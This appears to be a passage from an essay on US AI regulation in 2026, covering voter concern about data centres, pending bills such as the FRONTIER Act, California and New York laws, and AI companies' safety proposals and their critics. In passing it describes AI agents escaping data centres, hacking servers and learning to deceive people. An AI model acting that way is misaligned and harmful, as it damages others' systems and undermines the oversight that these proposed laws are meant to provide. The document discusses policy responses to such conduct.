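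Public alarm may also focus on data centres rather than on rogue agents. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites a November exit poll in which 56 per cent of voters said that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote. The question combined two issues, so someone whose electricity bill had doubled and someone who feared rogue agents could both have said yes. The measures that voters passed were about data centres, which need a lot of power and water. Six days after the election, the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance an energy bill that includes protections for customers' bills. These are reasonable things to want, but keeping a data centre out of a town does not protect it from an agent that escapes from one in another state.

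### What happened to the rules

Three Mile Island led to lasting rules because the United States already had a nuclear regulator with the power to refuse licences. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stopped licensing new plants for a time and tightened its requirements for training operators and preparing for emergencies. The industry set up its own inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, before the end of 1979. In 2026 the United States had no comparable regulator for AI, so frightened people could write letters and propose bills, but no official could order a company to stop training a model until it met a safety standard.

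Yudkowsky and Soares use two other examples to argue that a shock rarely produces the right rules unless somebody has prepared them. After COVID-19, they expected governments to restrict research that makes viruses more dangerous, since scientists couldn't rule out a laboratory accident as the cause of the pandemic. They say such research was continuing largely unrestricted worldwide as of August 2025. But after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States overthrew the government of Iraq, which was largely unconnected with the attacks, because some officials already wanted to.

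Some of the rules people discussed after July had already been proposed. Representative Jay Obernolte had introduced the FRONTIER Act in June. It would require AI companies to report incidents and accept independent audits, and would let the commerce secretary suspend work on a model that posed an imminent risk of catastrophe. By mid-November it had 11 co-sponsors from both parties. Others have proposed making companies liable when their agents hack someone, or requiring an off-switch that the government could order them to use. Kyler (2026), in *Reining in AI is a world-wide effort*, doubts that such safeguards would work on systems that have learned to deceive people.

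None of these bills had become law by late November. Pending bills expire when a Congress ends, and their sponsors have to introduce them again. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* reports that Sanders plans to bring back his ban in January. Democrats will then control both houses, but Trump could still veto what they pass.

The state laws do bind companies, but the main ones are older than the incidents. California's law on the most advanced models, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety plan, follow it and report serious incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act, which the state finished amending in the spring of 2026, takes effect in January 2027. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Mother Jones that state laws largely require companies to write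 their own safety plans and follow them. A company with a weak plan could break into somebody's servers without violating the plan, although it might violate other laws.

Matias and Zhang find further gaps in New York's law. It covers models based on how much money and computing power went into training them. A small model that runs as an agent with access to a bank account may be more dangerous than a large one that only answers questions, so they would judge risk by what a system can do and where people use it. They also say that the law gives some companies a reason to avoid reporting incidents, and that there is no agreed standard for what a report should contain. Without one, a year with few reports could mean either that AI had become safer or that companies were withholding reports.

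The companies themselves now say they want binding rules. OpenAI called for "mandatory national AI safety requirements" in September, the same day Hawley sent his letter. Dario Amodei's outline in November was more detailed. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, he proposed that companies assess a model's risks before training it or using it internally, and that the government be able to block unsafe models after independent tests. He also suggested that companies might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor.

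Critics doubted both the proposals and the company. Andrew Yoon of the AI safety nonprofit CivAI said the waiting periods would still let progress accelerate dramatically. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project said regulators don't know how to tell whether a model will become dangerous, so official approval might only make risky development look safe. Charlie Bullock of the policy institute LawAI agreed with many of the proposals, but said the only federal bill Anthropic had lobbied for was an industry draft that would override some state laws and limit the government's power to block models. He suggested that someone write the strong bill Amodei had described, and that Anthropic then say publicly whether it supported the bill.
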